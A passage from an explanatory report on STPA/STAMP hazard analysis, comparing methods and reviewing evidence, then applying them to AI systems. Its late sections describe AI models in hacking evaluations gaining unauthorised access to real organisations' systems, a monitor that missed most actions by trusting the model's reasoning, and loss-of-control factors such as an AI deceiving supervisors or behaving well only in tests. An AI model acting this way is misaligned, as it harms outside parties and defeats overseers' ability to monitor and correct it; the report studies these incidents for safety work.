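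According to Neogi and colleagues, STPA-Teaming can add causes because analysts can match an unsafe combination to one or more of the nine dynamics and look there for causes that nobody had considered systematically. This is plausible, and the double climb shows that analysing each controller separately can lead analysts to recommend the wrong constraint. But as with Harrington's prompts, a second look alone might have found something new, and here the second analyst had also invented the method.

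The search for causes is still the least systematic part. Neogi and colleagues report that analysts rely on rules of thumb at this stage, and that the researchers saw a need for a template that shows causal relationships explicitly in the system model. Two analysts could therefore start from the same list of combinations and write quite different scenarios.

In another MIT thesis from 2024, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Bishop applied the method to a different kind of team. The military is interested in using lasers to send data between aircraft because they can be more secure and efficient. But a laser link needs a clear line of sight and very accurate pointing, and the atmosphere can weaken the beam. A beam that spreads by one thousandth of a radian is only about 100 metres wide after 100 kilometres. Both aircraft are moving, so they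 have to cooperate continuously to keep the link.

This can go wrong when two aircraft try to establish a link. Suppose each can either sweep its beam across the sky or hold still and wait for the other's. If both wait, neither finds the other, and if both sweep, their beams may keep missing. The link is easiest to establish when one sweeps and the other waits. As with the order to climb, each aircraft's behaviour is sensible on its own, and only the combination can be wrong.

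Bishop applied STPA and STPA-Teaming to an early concept of such a link to look for ways the aircraft could lose communication. Some scenarios involved failed components or a single controller acting unsafely, while others involved flawed coordination between controllers. Bishop turned them into recommendations for the system's requirements, architecture, crew use and testing.

At this early stage, a rule about which aircraft sweeps first would take almost no effort to add. The thesis is evidence for STPA-Teaming mainly because it shows that someone other than Kopeikin could use the method on another type of system, but this evidence is not independent, because Leveson supervised both theses.

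### Choosing between STPA-Teaming and STPA-Coordination

Pennington and colleagues describe STPA-Coordination as an analysis of coordination between decision-makers in a *system of systems*, a group of systems that work together but could each operate alone. The analyst starts with the relationship between two decision-makers, who may control different things, such as a Patriot crew controlling missiles and a pilot controlling an aircraft. In STPA-Teaming, the analyst starts with a set of actions by controllers who share one process.

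The workload also grows differently. The table compares the number of questions if the analyst applies Johnson's nine elements once to every pair of controllers, the full number of combinations in STPA-Teaming, and the number of rows if the analyst first treats the team as one controller.

| Controllers | Actions | Pairs × nine elements | All combinations | Rows for the team as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
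| 2 | 2 | 9 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 512 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 135 | 4,096 | 4 |

These figures do not measure hours of work, because a computer can list the combinations, while a person has to think about each of the 135 questions. The last column also understates the final number of rows, since the analyst has to split some of them again. The table does show what makes each method laborious. STPA-Coordination becomes long when there are many decision-makers. In STPA-Teaming, abstraction keeps extra controllers manageable, but every extra action doubles the number of rows.

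STPA-Teaming is better for finding gaps, overlaps and badly timed handovers, as long as the analyst can list the actions. The table then includes every combination of those actions, even ones nobody would think of in a discussion. The method suits a cockpit where the pilot and software can both fly the aircraft, or a drone that is handed from one operator to another.

STPA-Coordination is better suited to problems that arise before anyone chooses an action. For example, the Norwegian operators sometimes could not tell an order from a remark. A table of commands has no row for such an ambiguous sentence, but an analyst who asks about authority and communication is likely to find the problem. STPA-Coordination is also better suited to cases where two organisations have different goals or teams compete for the same landing pad.

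Many systems need some of both kinds of analysis. For the Norwegian drone with a low battery, a table of combinations would include "neither operator recalls the drone" and "one operator recalls it while the other orders it to follow the truck". It would also show which of these the drone's automatic return could prevent. Johnson's questions would help explain why two trained people, both aware of the low battery, might leave the drone in the air.

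## How complete, repeatable and costly STPA is

Supporters of STPA claim that analysts find more hazards with it than with older methods, that they find the hazards that matter, that different analysts get the same results, and that the work is affordable. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a team can list many hazards and still miss the flaw that causes the next accident, or find that flaw only because one member happened to know about it.

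In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson makes the strong claim that when people compared STPA with other methods, it found everything they found, and more. According to *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, STPA's results are often described as a superset of those of traditional techniques, but the analyst should also expect more variables to assess.

### Longer lists

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault tree analysis and FMEA at the University of Stuttgart. They divided 21 students, most of them on master's courses, into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system, and every method was used once on every system. For each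 method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours for the analysis. Each group then merged its members' results into one list of software safety requirements.

| Average result | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all reported types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time needed | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

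The STPA lists were the longest, and the differences in the first row were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the measure in that row "recall", but nobody had a complete list of requirements to compare the results with. The three averages add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that a requirement found with two methods was counted twice. The first row therefore cannot show whether the STPA lists included the requirements found with the other two methods.

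The second row is more useful for testing Leveson's claim. A type is a category such as "missing input" or "wrong output", and the total covers every type found by any of the methods. On average the STPA groups reported 70 per cent of these, so they missed about three in ten types that groups using other methods had found. The participants were beginners with only two hours, and experts might have missed fewer. But "everything, and more" was not true of these groups, even though the list of types came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which probably favoured STPA.

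The experiment was also small, with 21 students producing only nine lists, three for each method. Its measures did not account for how important each requirement was. Neither author developed STPA, although both published a paper with Leveson in the same year.

*A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* describes several other comparisons, which had mixed results. One team found STPA better than bow-tie diagrams for mobile robots but still recommended using both. Another applied STPA, HAZOP, FMEA and a fourth method to a car's automatic brakes and concluded that each had advantages and disadvantages. Together with the Stuttgart experiment, these results support the claim that STPA usually yields more, particularly about software, but they do not support dropping the other methods.

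### Flaws that had already caused trouble

To test whether analysts find the hazards that matter, researchers need a system with a dangerous flaw that they know about but the analysts don't. *Comparative Analysis of Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP) and Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a 2022 paper by Jamal, Arif and colleagues on MIT's list of STAMP publications, describes such a test. Two qualified teams, one using HAZOP and the other STPA, analysed a real system without knowing that its flaws had led to a costly incident. The STPA team identified hazardous behaviour by people and automation that the HAZOP team missed, and made recommendations that would have prevented the incident.

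This is a better test than counting requirements, and a new team applied HAZOP afresh. However, only one team used each method, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from the skill of the team. John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, co-wrote the paper.

Thomas also led the two largest trials with regulators. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes the first, in which 59 staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attended some or all of a series of seminars and workshops. The organisers randomly assigned workshop participants to groups of two to eight and gave them descriptions of two real systems from nuclear plants. Each system contained flaws that its designers and reviewers had overlooked, and although the groups did not know this, every group found real flaws.

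*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes the second trial. About 20 specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took part, along with others from its European and Brazilian counterparts, NASA, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. They learned STPA and applied it to systems that regulators had already approved. A separate team collected reports of what had gone wrong with these systems in service, and the specialists saw the reports only after their analysis.

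vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, give an example. Some aircraft have a program that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust on the ground, for instance while the pilots are abandoning a take-off. One unsafe control action is that the program shuts down an engine in flight. For this to happen, the program must believe that the aircraft is on the ground and that the engine is stuck, which it infers when the thrust is high but the pilots have commanded low thrust. That combination does not require a fault, because an engine needs time to slow down after a pilot pulls the lever back.

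The analysis identified three ways for such a program to shut down both engines. One required two failures, another required one, and the third required no failures, only an interaction between three systems when a pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions. The collected reports included two cases, from 2016 and 2018, in which the program had shut down both engines. In the second, the aircraft was stuck on the runway after landing because the crew could not restart the engines. Maintenance staff found no failed component. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws behind both events exactly matched those STPA had identified.

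These results are good evidence that people new to STPA can use it to find serious flaws that professional teams have missed. They are weaker evidence that STPA is better than the older methods, for three reasons:

- The organisers chose systems in which the standard process was already known to have missed something. To compare the methods fairly, they would also need systems in which it had worked well, to see whether STPA users miss anything there.
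- A group that writes down 200 scenarios is more likely to include the right one than a group that writes down 20. Without the number of wrong or trivial scenarios, a match is hard to judge.
- The participants did not know about the flaws, but they could put questions to an expert facilitator. If the facilitator knows the answer, even a neutral reply can steer a group, so a fully blind test has to keep the facilitator in the dark too.

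The aviation trial also included a survey. Of those asked, 87 per cent thought that safety assessments should include STPA, and 75 per cent thought that they would. The survey also asked about the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which had crashed after software repeatedly pushed the nose down. On this question, 69 per cent believed that STPA would catch such problems more reliably than current practice, and 25 per cent gave no answer. The percentages are consistent with only 16 respondents, all of whom knew by then what had gone wrong with the 737 MAX. The survey shows that experienced regulators found STPA convincing, though the report notes that their answers are not the official position of any agency.

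ICAO also gives safety experts guidance on STPA in *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024). This guidance makes STPA easier for airlines and regulators to adopt, but it is not a further test of whether the method works.

### Agreement between analysts

If two competent teams analyse the same drone and get quite different results, a manager who pays for one analysis is relying partly on luck. Researchers measure both *intra-rater reliability*, which is how closely an analyst's results agree when they repeat the work later, and *inter-rater reliability*, which is how closely different analysts' results agree. *Validity* is separate from reliability and is usually measured by comparing an analyst's results with those of experts.

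The most direct independent test of STPA is *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022), which compared it with EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, two other methods for studying whole systems of people and machines. Participants applied the methods on two occasions. The researchers measured reliability by how well each person's two analyses agreed, and validity by how well they matched an expert reference. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. None of STPA's developers took part, but Stanton and another author, Paul Salmon, had helped to develop the competing methods.

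The researchers used *signal detection theory*, which sorts every possible answer into four groups. Suppose that an analyst's first list is used to predict the second. A hit (H) is an item on both lists, a miss (M) is only on the second, a false alarm (FA) is only on the first, and a correct rejection (CR) is on neither. From these come three measures:

- hit rate = H / (H + M)
- false alarm rate = FA / (FA + CR)
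- Matthews correlation = (H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the first list doesn't help predict the second. Researchers in this field treat about 0.8 as strong and 0.5 as moderate.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) gives detailed figures of this kind for CAST, the STAMP method for investigating accidents. Thirty safety practitioners analysed a March 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian, then repeated the analysis four weeks later. They also used two other methods. In AcciMap, which goes back to Rasmussen, the analyst places causes at different levels of society and draws links between them. In AcciNet, the analyst attaches causes to a network of tasks. To compare results between people, the researchers selected ten experienced participants and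 compared each one's second analysis with those of the other nine.

| Matthews correlation | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same analyst, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Different analysts | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

Analysts agreed with one another significantly more when using CAST than when using either of the other methods, even though one of the researchers had developed AcciNet. But CAST's agreement score of 0.49 is far below 0.8. The analysts using CAST were about as consistent with one another as the larger group was with its own earlier work, so the disagreement does not come only from differences between people.

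For CAST, the analysts received 17 causes of the crash. They first assigned each cause to one of 14 control or feedback links, then identified the kind of control flaw. The first step has 17 × 14 = 238 possible pairings of cause and link. If two analysts agree on the link for 10 causes and disagree on 7, the result is 10 hits, 7 misses, 7 false alarms and 214 correct rejections. The hit rate is then 59 per cent and the correlation is 0.56. The false alarm rate is only 3 per cent, but a low rate is easy to achieve because most of the 238 pairings were never plausible.

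When analysts repeated the second part, classifying the flaws, after four weeks, their average hit rate was 43 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for assigning the causes. This is another sign that Leveson's categories of control flaws are a poor basis for counting causes. A real investigation leaves even more room for disagreement, because investigators start without the list of causes and finished control structure that the participants in this test had.

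An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared analyses by trained practitioners with an expert analysis and again found only a weak to moderate match for CAST. In four independent analyses of the *Sewol* ferry disaster in South Korea, the causes that analysts identified overlapped by 65 per cent using CAST and 38 per cent using AcciMap. These percentages leave out correct rejections, so they are not comparable with the correlations.

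Supporters of STPA can reply that people worked alone in these tests, whereas the *STPA Handbook* recommends teams from several disciplines. In the NRC workshops, groups of about four or more produced the most consistent results, although the organisers observed this rather than measuring it. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* similarly found that individuals using Net-HARMS performed poorly, but that validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the individuals' results.

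Pooling analysts' findings makes them less likely to miss a hazard. If each analyst has a 50 per cent chance of finding a certain hazard, four working independently have a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of finding it between them. In practice the gain is smaller, because people with the same training and the same diagram tend to overlook the same things. Pooling also collects everyone's mistakes, so the team needs a way to remove them, but an apparent "false alarm" may be a real hazard that the experts left out.

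### Time, training and large tables

In the Stuttgart experiment, the STPA groups took 22 minutes longer than the FMEA groups and 28 minutes longer than the groups that drew fault trees. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner therefore call STPA less efficient. Going by the averages, though, the students using STPA wrote about 10 per cent more requirements per minute than those using FMEA, and about 45 per cent more than those using fault trees. Whether the extra requirements were worth the time depends on how many of them an engineer would keep.

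A full course in STPA takes 80 hours, so training four people takes 320 working hours before they start on a project. Both regulators' reports also recommend an expert facilitator. Thomas and Van Houdt say this role typically requires years of experience leading large projects. The advice may be sound, since the NRC's staff also said that access to an expert was important. But STPA's founders have an interest in the demand for experts, because they have set up an organisation to certify people in the method.

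The aviation specialists expected STPA to lower costs by simplifying safety assessments and reviews. They described the methods required today as burdensome, so STPA could be expensive and still save money. But their exercises were small, and the organisers did not design the trial to cover a full certification project, so the saving is only a prediction.

STPA also takes more work as its tables grow. Analysts can keep the tables short by working at a high level first, but that takes skill. The only specific difficulty with the STPA process that the NRC's participants reported was keeping the analysis at a high functional level. Beginners who are technical experts tend to go straight to the details they know. The difficulty did not come up again in later workshops, after more practice, so organisations can expect their first analysis to be the slowest.

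### Ranking hazards without probabilities

When assessing a risk, the NRC asks what can go wrong, what the consequences would be, and how likely it is. STPA starts from the consequences and helps identify what can go wrong, but it doesn't estimate likelihood. A company that has found 300 scenarios and can afford to deal with only 50 this year therefore needs some other way to choose among them.

One reply is to use STPA alongside a method that does calculate probabilities. NRC staff discussed this at a forum and regarded STPA as complementary to *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which analysts estimate how likely various accidents are at a plant. A probabilistic assessment usually represents a plant in a typical state, and those for American commercial reactors have included software only in very simple form. STPA covers software and unusual conditions better, and it could show analysts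 which common causes their probabilistic assessment has left out. The staff also noted that probabilistic assessments have uncovered design problems.

Another reply is to replace probability with something engineers can judge more easily. Most military projects in the United States use a *risk matrix*, a grid that plots the severity of an accident against its likelihood. Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, keep a matrix but use the effectiveness of the protective measures as a proxy for probability. They demonstrated the method on a future military rotorcraft.

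Suppose two scenarios for the drone fleet both end in a collision. In one, the fleet controller plans from an old position, and the designers have responded by blocking any plan based on old data. In the other, the operator overlooks a warning, and the designers have made it louder. The second scenario ranks higher because a louder warning still depends on a busy person noticing it. Engineers can make this judgement without a failure rate for software or human attention.

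But the ranking can mislead when situations differ greatly in how often they arise. A poorly protected scenario that needs two rare storms on the same day would rank above a moderately protected one that could occur every morning. Where a company has good records of these frequencies, it should use them. El Badaoui and colleagues' method for ranking unsafe control actions, which includes simulation, is one way to add such information.

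### Knowing when to stop

A fault tree ends when every branch has reached a basic event, although the analyst may have left out a branch. The first three steps of STPA also have a fairly clear end. The third is finished when the analyst has checked every control action against the four types and, if using Thomas's context tables, has done so in every listed context. The fourth step has no such end, because the analyst can always ask why once more. For example, a display did not show a conflict because the position was old, the position was old because the radio link was slow, and the link was slow because someone bought a cheaper radio.

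A practical rule is to stop analysing a scenario once it leads to a testable requirement that further explanation would not change. This limits the depth of each scenario but does not reveal which scenarios are missing.

Ecologists have a method for a similar problem, estimating how many fish live in a lake from two separate catches. Applied to hazard analysis, two teams would work independently on the same system. If the first finds a scenarios, the second finds b, and c of them are the same, the estimated total is

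a × b / c.

With 40 scenarios from one team, 30 from the other and 20 in common, the estimated total is 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 are probably missing. The true number is likely to be higher, since both teams will tend to find the obvious scenarios and miss the obscure ones. Using two teams also doubles the cost, so the method makes most sense for a small part of a system where mistakes would be very serious.

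Nuclear plants often use *diversity*, meaning a second system built in a different way, to protect against software errors. Completeness matters to regulators because an applicant might propose to omit the second system on the grounds that STPA had identified all the significant hazards. The NRC's staff wrote in 2021 that they were not ready to judge such an application. They had no guidance for reviewing one, no criteria for the analysts' competence, and no good understanding of what makes one STPA better than another. In 2024, the FAA's specialists reported similar gaps at their own agency.

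Their caution is reasonable, because a single missed hazard can be enough to cause an accident if the analysis is used to justify removing protection. When STPA is used to add to existing protection, it can help even if an analyst misses a third of the hazards.

### Other methods for teams of people and machines

STPA also has competitors from research on how people work. Hollnagel's *functional resonance analysis method* (FRAM) is based on his view that everyday variation explains both success and failure. The analyst lists the functions a system must perform and describes six aspects of each: input, output, the conditions that must already hold, the resources it uses, what controls it, and how much time it has. The analyst then considers how each function normally varies and how several small variations could add up.

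In a FRAM model of the Norwegian drone team, one function is to bring a drone home. Its input is the battery warning, its resource is the remaining charge, and one of its conditions is a free landing pad. Suppose the warning comes slightly late, the headwind is slightly stronger than usual, and another drone takes slightly longer to clear the pad. Each of these is unremarkable alone, but together they can use up the battery. An analyst using STPA could arrive at the same scenario, but would start from a late or missing command, and here every command may have been normal. FRAM makes this kind of accident easier to think of, but it does not give the analyst a fixed set of unsafe commands to check.

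*Event analysis of systemic teamwork* (EAST) describes a team as three networks, one of tasks, one of people and machines, and one of the information that passes between them. Hulme and colleagues tested the "broken links" version, EAST-BL, in which the analyst removes one connection at a time and asks what would follow. Removing the message "drone 2 low battery" quickly shows that the mission operator might give the drone another task. The procedure is simple, and it is hard to miss a connection if the networks are right. It is less suited to the problem the Norwegian researchers found, in which the message arrived but the listener could not tell whether it was an order.

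In Net-HARMS, the analyst starts with the tasks and asks how each could go wrong, for example by being late or incomplete, and then how that would affect connected tasks. This helps identify risks that spread from one part of a team to another.

The test by Hulme and colleagues gives no strong reason to prefer any one of EAST-BL, Net-HARMS and STPA for its accuracy, so the choice can depend on the problem. STPA is the most natural choice when designers need constraints on particular commands, and FRAM is when nobody yet understands how people do the work in practice.

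Studies of autonomous ships are more favourable to STPA. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* compares STPA with a form of scenario analysis for a ship that people supervise from land. It cites a review of 29 methods in which STPA met every criterion. Scenario analysis was not in the review but meets many of the criteria, which include whether a method works early in a project and whether it can deal with communication between ship and shore. These criteria describe what a method can be used for, so a method could meet all of them even if its users often overlooked real hazards.

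### Having a language model do the work

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could change how much work all these methods take. In 2023, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* suggested that they might propose links between causes to analysts, though this still needed testing. In STPA, a model could draft unsafe control actions, suggest variables missing from a context table, or flag that "operator" and "pilot" are two names for the same person. It would help less with building the tables, since an ordinary program can already list every combination.

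Engineers still have to judge the scenarios, however quickly they are written. If a model produces 1,000 scenarios in a few minutes and an engineer needs three minutes to check each one, the checking takes 50 hours. A long list would also be even weaker evidence of a good analysis than it is now, because producing one would take very little effort.

The tests that researchers have used on people would also work for language models, with some changes. Running a model several times on the same system would show how repeatable its results are, and the Matthews correlation would measure the agreement between runs. Having it analyse a system that suffered an accident, without revealing the flaw behind it, would show whether it finds the flaws that matter. The accident must not be a famous one, because the model's training data probably includes accounts of cases such as the Warsaw overrun and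 the Mars Polar Lander, and it could name the flaw from memory without any analysis. Unpublished incidents, such as those in a regulator's or manufacturer's files, would make a fairer test.

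## Organisations that build and run AI systems

Engineers can also apply STPA to the organisation behind an AI system, with the development or use of that system as the controlled process. Crombie and Byrne did this in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (2023) at the Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit that supports government space programmes. Managers there write weekly reports about their customers, and two language models search the reports for problems that affect several customers at once. The analysis identified 13 control loops. In one, developers tune a model until it gives few enough false alarms. In another, the chief engineer's office trains managers to report bad news and tracks how much they report. The second loop matters because tuning cannot help a model find problems that managers don't report, and an analyst who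 studied only the models would overlook it.

The table outlines a fuller control structure for a program that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approve the program or order its withdrawal | Test results, incident reports |
| Company managers | Set the budget, release date and safety requirements | Evaluators' findings, complaints from hospitals |
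| Data team | Choose and label the patient records used for training | Checks of the data, errors that developers notice |
| Developers | Choose the type of model and the alarm threshold | Test scores, doctors' comments |
| Evaluators | Pass or block a new version | Results on new patients |
| Hospital, as the deployer | Decide who uses the program and how | Missed cases, false alarms |
| Doctors, as the users | Order blood tests and start treatment | The alarm, the baby's condition |

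Most of these people control the program only indirectly. As with the neural network brakes discussed earlier, developers choose the training data and the design but not exactly what the model learns. It is therefore more useful for an analyst to include data collection in the system boundary than to draw the boundary around the model alone, because people make decisions about data collection that they could change.

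### Three case studies

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three AI systems in *From Silos to Systems* (2024, since revised) to find out what the method needs when used on such systems. The first was a sepsis program like the one above, which a Dutch hospital was running in the background for research. The second, at the research stage in Canada, uses reinforcement learning to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without anyone approving each dose. The third was a type of product, text-to-image models that artists use to draw video storyboards.

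For each system, Rismani and colleagues drew separate control structures for three parts of its development or use. These are some of the hazards they found, each with a loss scenario:

| System and part of the process | Hazard | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis program, data collection | The training data contain signs that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis | The data team did not ask doctors which records to use |
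| Insulin program, operation | The patient receives more insulin than needed | The glucose sensor gives a wrong reading |
| Text-to-image model, data processing | The training data contain harmful content | The team that sets the filtering rules has too many reviews to finish, so the product team uses old filters |

A sepsis model trained on such data could score well on old records by detecting the doctor's suspicion, and then give no warning until a doctor was already worried. This hazard is easy to miss because a test on similar records would not reveal it.

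The paper turns its lessons into a guideline called PHASE, which adapts each step of STPA. In the first step, analysts look for losses of privacy, quality of life or diversity as well as deaths and damage. This is mainly a change of emphasis, since STPA already lets stakeholders name any loss they refuse to accept.

The change to the second step is more useful. The sepsis alarm is feedback if the hospital lets doctors ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm is in effect an order, and a false alarm becomes an unsafe control action. Rismani and colleagues drew a diagram for each case. The software is the same in both, so an analyst has to know the hospital's policy to draw the right one.

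They left the third step almost unchanged, but sorted the unsafe control actions into malfunctions, poor design or misuse, and coordination failures. In the fourth step they added scenarios in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what a system can do before anyone adjusts the safeguards. They call these scenarios unique to AI, but the pattern closely resembles the asynchronous evolution that Leveson described in the Black Hawk case. The main difference is speed, because a developer can replace a model overnight, while doctors may need months to learn how the new one behaves.

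Some of the published hazards are really causes, such as the physician misunderstanding the program's output. The hazard in that case would be that a baby with sepsis goes untreated, which could also happen if the physician reads the alarm correctly but cannot get a blood test done.

The case studies show that one analyst, advised by specialists, could apply STPA to three very different kinds of AI. For the text-to-image models, each part took 10 to 12 hours. The analyst checked the hazards against published research, so many were already known, but the paper reports some that seemed new, such as the effect of English-word filters on how language changes. Rismani and colleagues did not have a second team analyse the same systems with another method, and none of their cases involved an agent that carries out long tasks by itself.

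### Losing control of an AI system

In STAMP, control is lost whenever a system no longer stays within its safety constraints. This meaning is broader than those used in discussions of AI risk, where "loss of control" can refer to a powerful system suddenly escaping from a laboratory or a society slowly becoming dependent on machines. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STAMP's definition to sort the possible causes of loss of control by where in the control loop they arise. That loop consists of people supervising a process that contains an AI system, and covers only the period when the system is in use.

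| Part of the loop | Causal factors |
|---|---|
| How people decide what to do | Safety rules are missing because AI develops faster than regulation; the organisation depends on the system too much to switch it off; officials relax the rules after a lucky period without accidents; people react too slowly |
| What people believe about the AI | They do not know that training rewarded a slightly different goal from the intended one, that the AI behaves well only during tests, that it is more or less capable than they think, or that conditions have changed since training |
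| The process that contains the AI | The AI does not carry out a command because it has other goals, ranks its goals differently, or would cause a hazard by obeying |
| Commands and feedback | A command arrives late; the AI gives its supervisors false information; it rejects a genuine command as coming from an impostor |

The full table by Barrett and colleagues also links each factor to a characteristic of AI, such as deception or speed. An engineer can use it to trace a hazard back to its cause, and a regulator can use it to see what a given characteristic might lead to.

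One example applies the framework to an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads private chats and flags possible bomb plots. Supervisors check samples of both flagged and unflagged chats. In one scenario, someone adds a keyword to the agent's instructions, which unexpectedly makes the agent worse at detecting other threats.

The samples might not reveal the change for a long time. Suppose that one in 10,000 unflagged chats contains a missed threat and that the supervisors read 200 unflagged chats a day. They would then find a missed threat about once every 50 days. The diagram includes this feedback channel, but it is far too slow to prevent an attack. It would be better to test the agent with invented bomb plots after every change to its instructions and count how many it flags.

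As the example shows, the table's entries are prompts that need more work. Like "sensor failure", "the AI has other goals" is not a finished scenario. Barrett and colleagues call their list preliminary and did not compare it with other methods. They also left out groups of AI agents, systems that modify themselves, and the managers and regulators above the supervisors.

### Tests that reached real systems

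In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in tests of its models' hacking skills. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration let the models reach the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The analysis below is an original illustration based on Anthropic's accounts, not a published CAST.

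The hazard was that a model running without its usual safeguards could act on systems outside the exercise. Three controllers could have prevented this:

| Controller | Role | Process model | Missing or discounted feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wrote the prompts and ran the models without their usual safeguards | The test environment is sealed | No careful check of every connection beforehand, and no monitoring that could stop a run |
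| Irregular, Anthropic's evaluation partner | Built the test environment | The test environment is sealed | No warning that the internet was reachable |
| The Claude model | Chose each action | Whatever it can reach is part of the exercise | Signs that the systems were real |

One unsafe control action was starting a test without safeguards when the environment had an open internet connection. Another was Anthropic's failure to stop a run when the model had reached an outside system. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time to intervene. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. An investigator would next ask which of the two was responsible for checking the connection.

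The models took on the companies' false belief because the prompt stated it as fact. They then encountered plenty of evidence against it. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 each piece of output from its run in isolation, they classed 79 per cent as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning described the systems as probably real for only 1 per cent of its actions.

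A false process model only partly explains what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of restarts, up from about 11 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed near 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time. An analyst would therefore also look for a flaw in how the model chose its actions, which Anthropic calls recklessness.

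Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In its reasoning, it described the target as a real website but treated it as part of the exercise because the site was reachable and had almost the same name as the fictional company. In restarts, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of restarts in which the model still engaged with the site from 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. An incident report could describe both models as "attacking a real company", but Claude Opus 4.7 needed clearer information about what it was allowed to do, whereas the other model needed better evidence about where it was.

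The models also needed a way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It issued a command to end the task, but another misconfiguration kept the command from working, and the model tried to give up seven more times. In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave an internal research model a working command for ending an impossible task. The model used it in every restart, within four turns of finding that its target was down.

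Monitoring might not have helped. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring programs on the Mythos 5 transcript, the program flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the program to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the program flagged about half. A monitor that relies on the account of the situation given by the controller it is checking can end up with the same false process model.

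Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) includes the missing constraints among its measures. Testers must check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable, state which systems are in scope, and monitor each run so that they can end it. Prompts should also contain instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies when a misconfigured network makes the claim false.

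Instructions are not enough, though. In restarts of the Mythos 5 run, a reminder of the scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if it came three turns earlier. Leaving out the connection altogether is a passive control, and its effect does not weaken over later turns.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also misaligned. An investigator using STAMP would have examined both from the start and also asked about training. Anthropic reports that it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks. The company suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents but has not found a single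 root cause.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company under examination. The restarts are also imperfect experiments, because each began from a record of the model's earlier actions, which may have made the model more likely to continue. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate with access to transcripts and staff.

### STAMP's assumptions and general-purpose agents

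The insulin program in the Canadian study has one job and two commands, which set how much insulin to deliver and when. A *general-purpose agent*, an AI system that can use a computer for many kinds of work, is harder to fit into a control structure.

An analyst usually starts with each controller's responsibilities, but a general-purpose agent gets its job from whoever is using it. The analyst can adapt fairly easily by writing down a few limits that apply to every job, such as "the agent must not act on systems its operator has not listed", and adding the responsibilities for each important use. Rismani and colleagues took a similar approach to text-to-image models. "Use of the demo" was too vague to analyse, so they limited the analysis to making and publishing a particular storyboard. If agents join or leave during the work, the analyst also has to account for those changes, as in STPA-Teaming.

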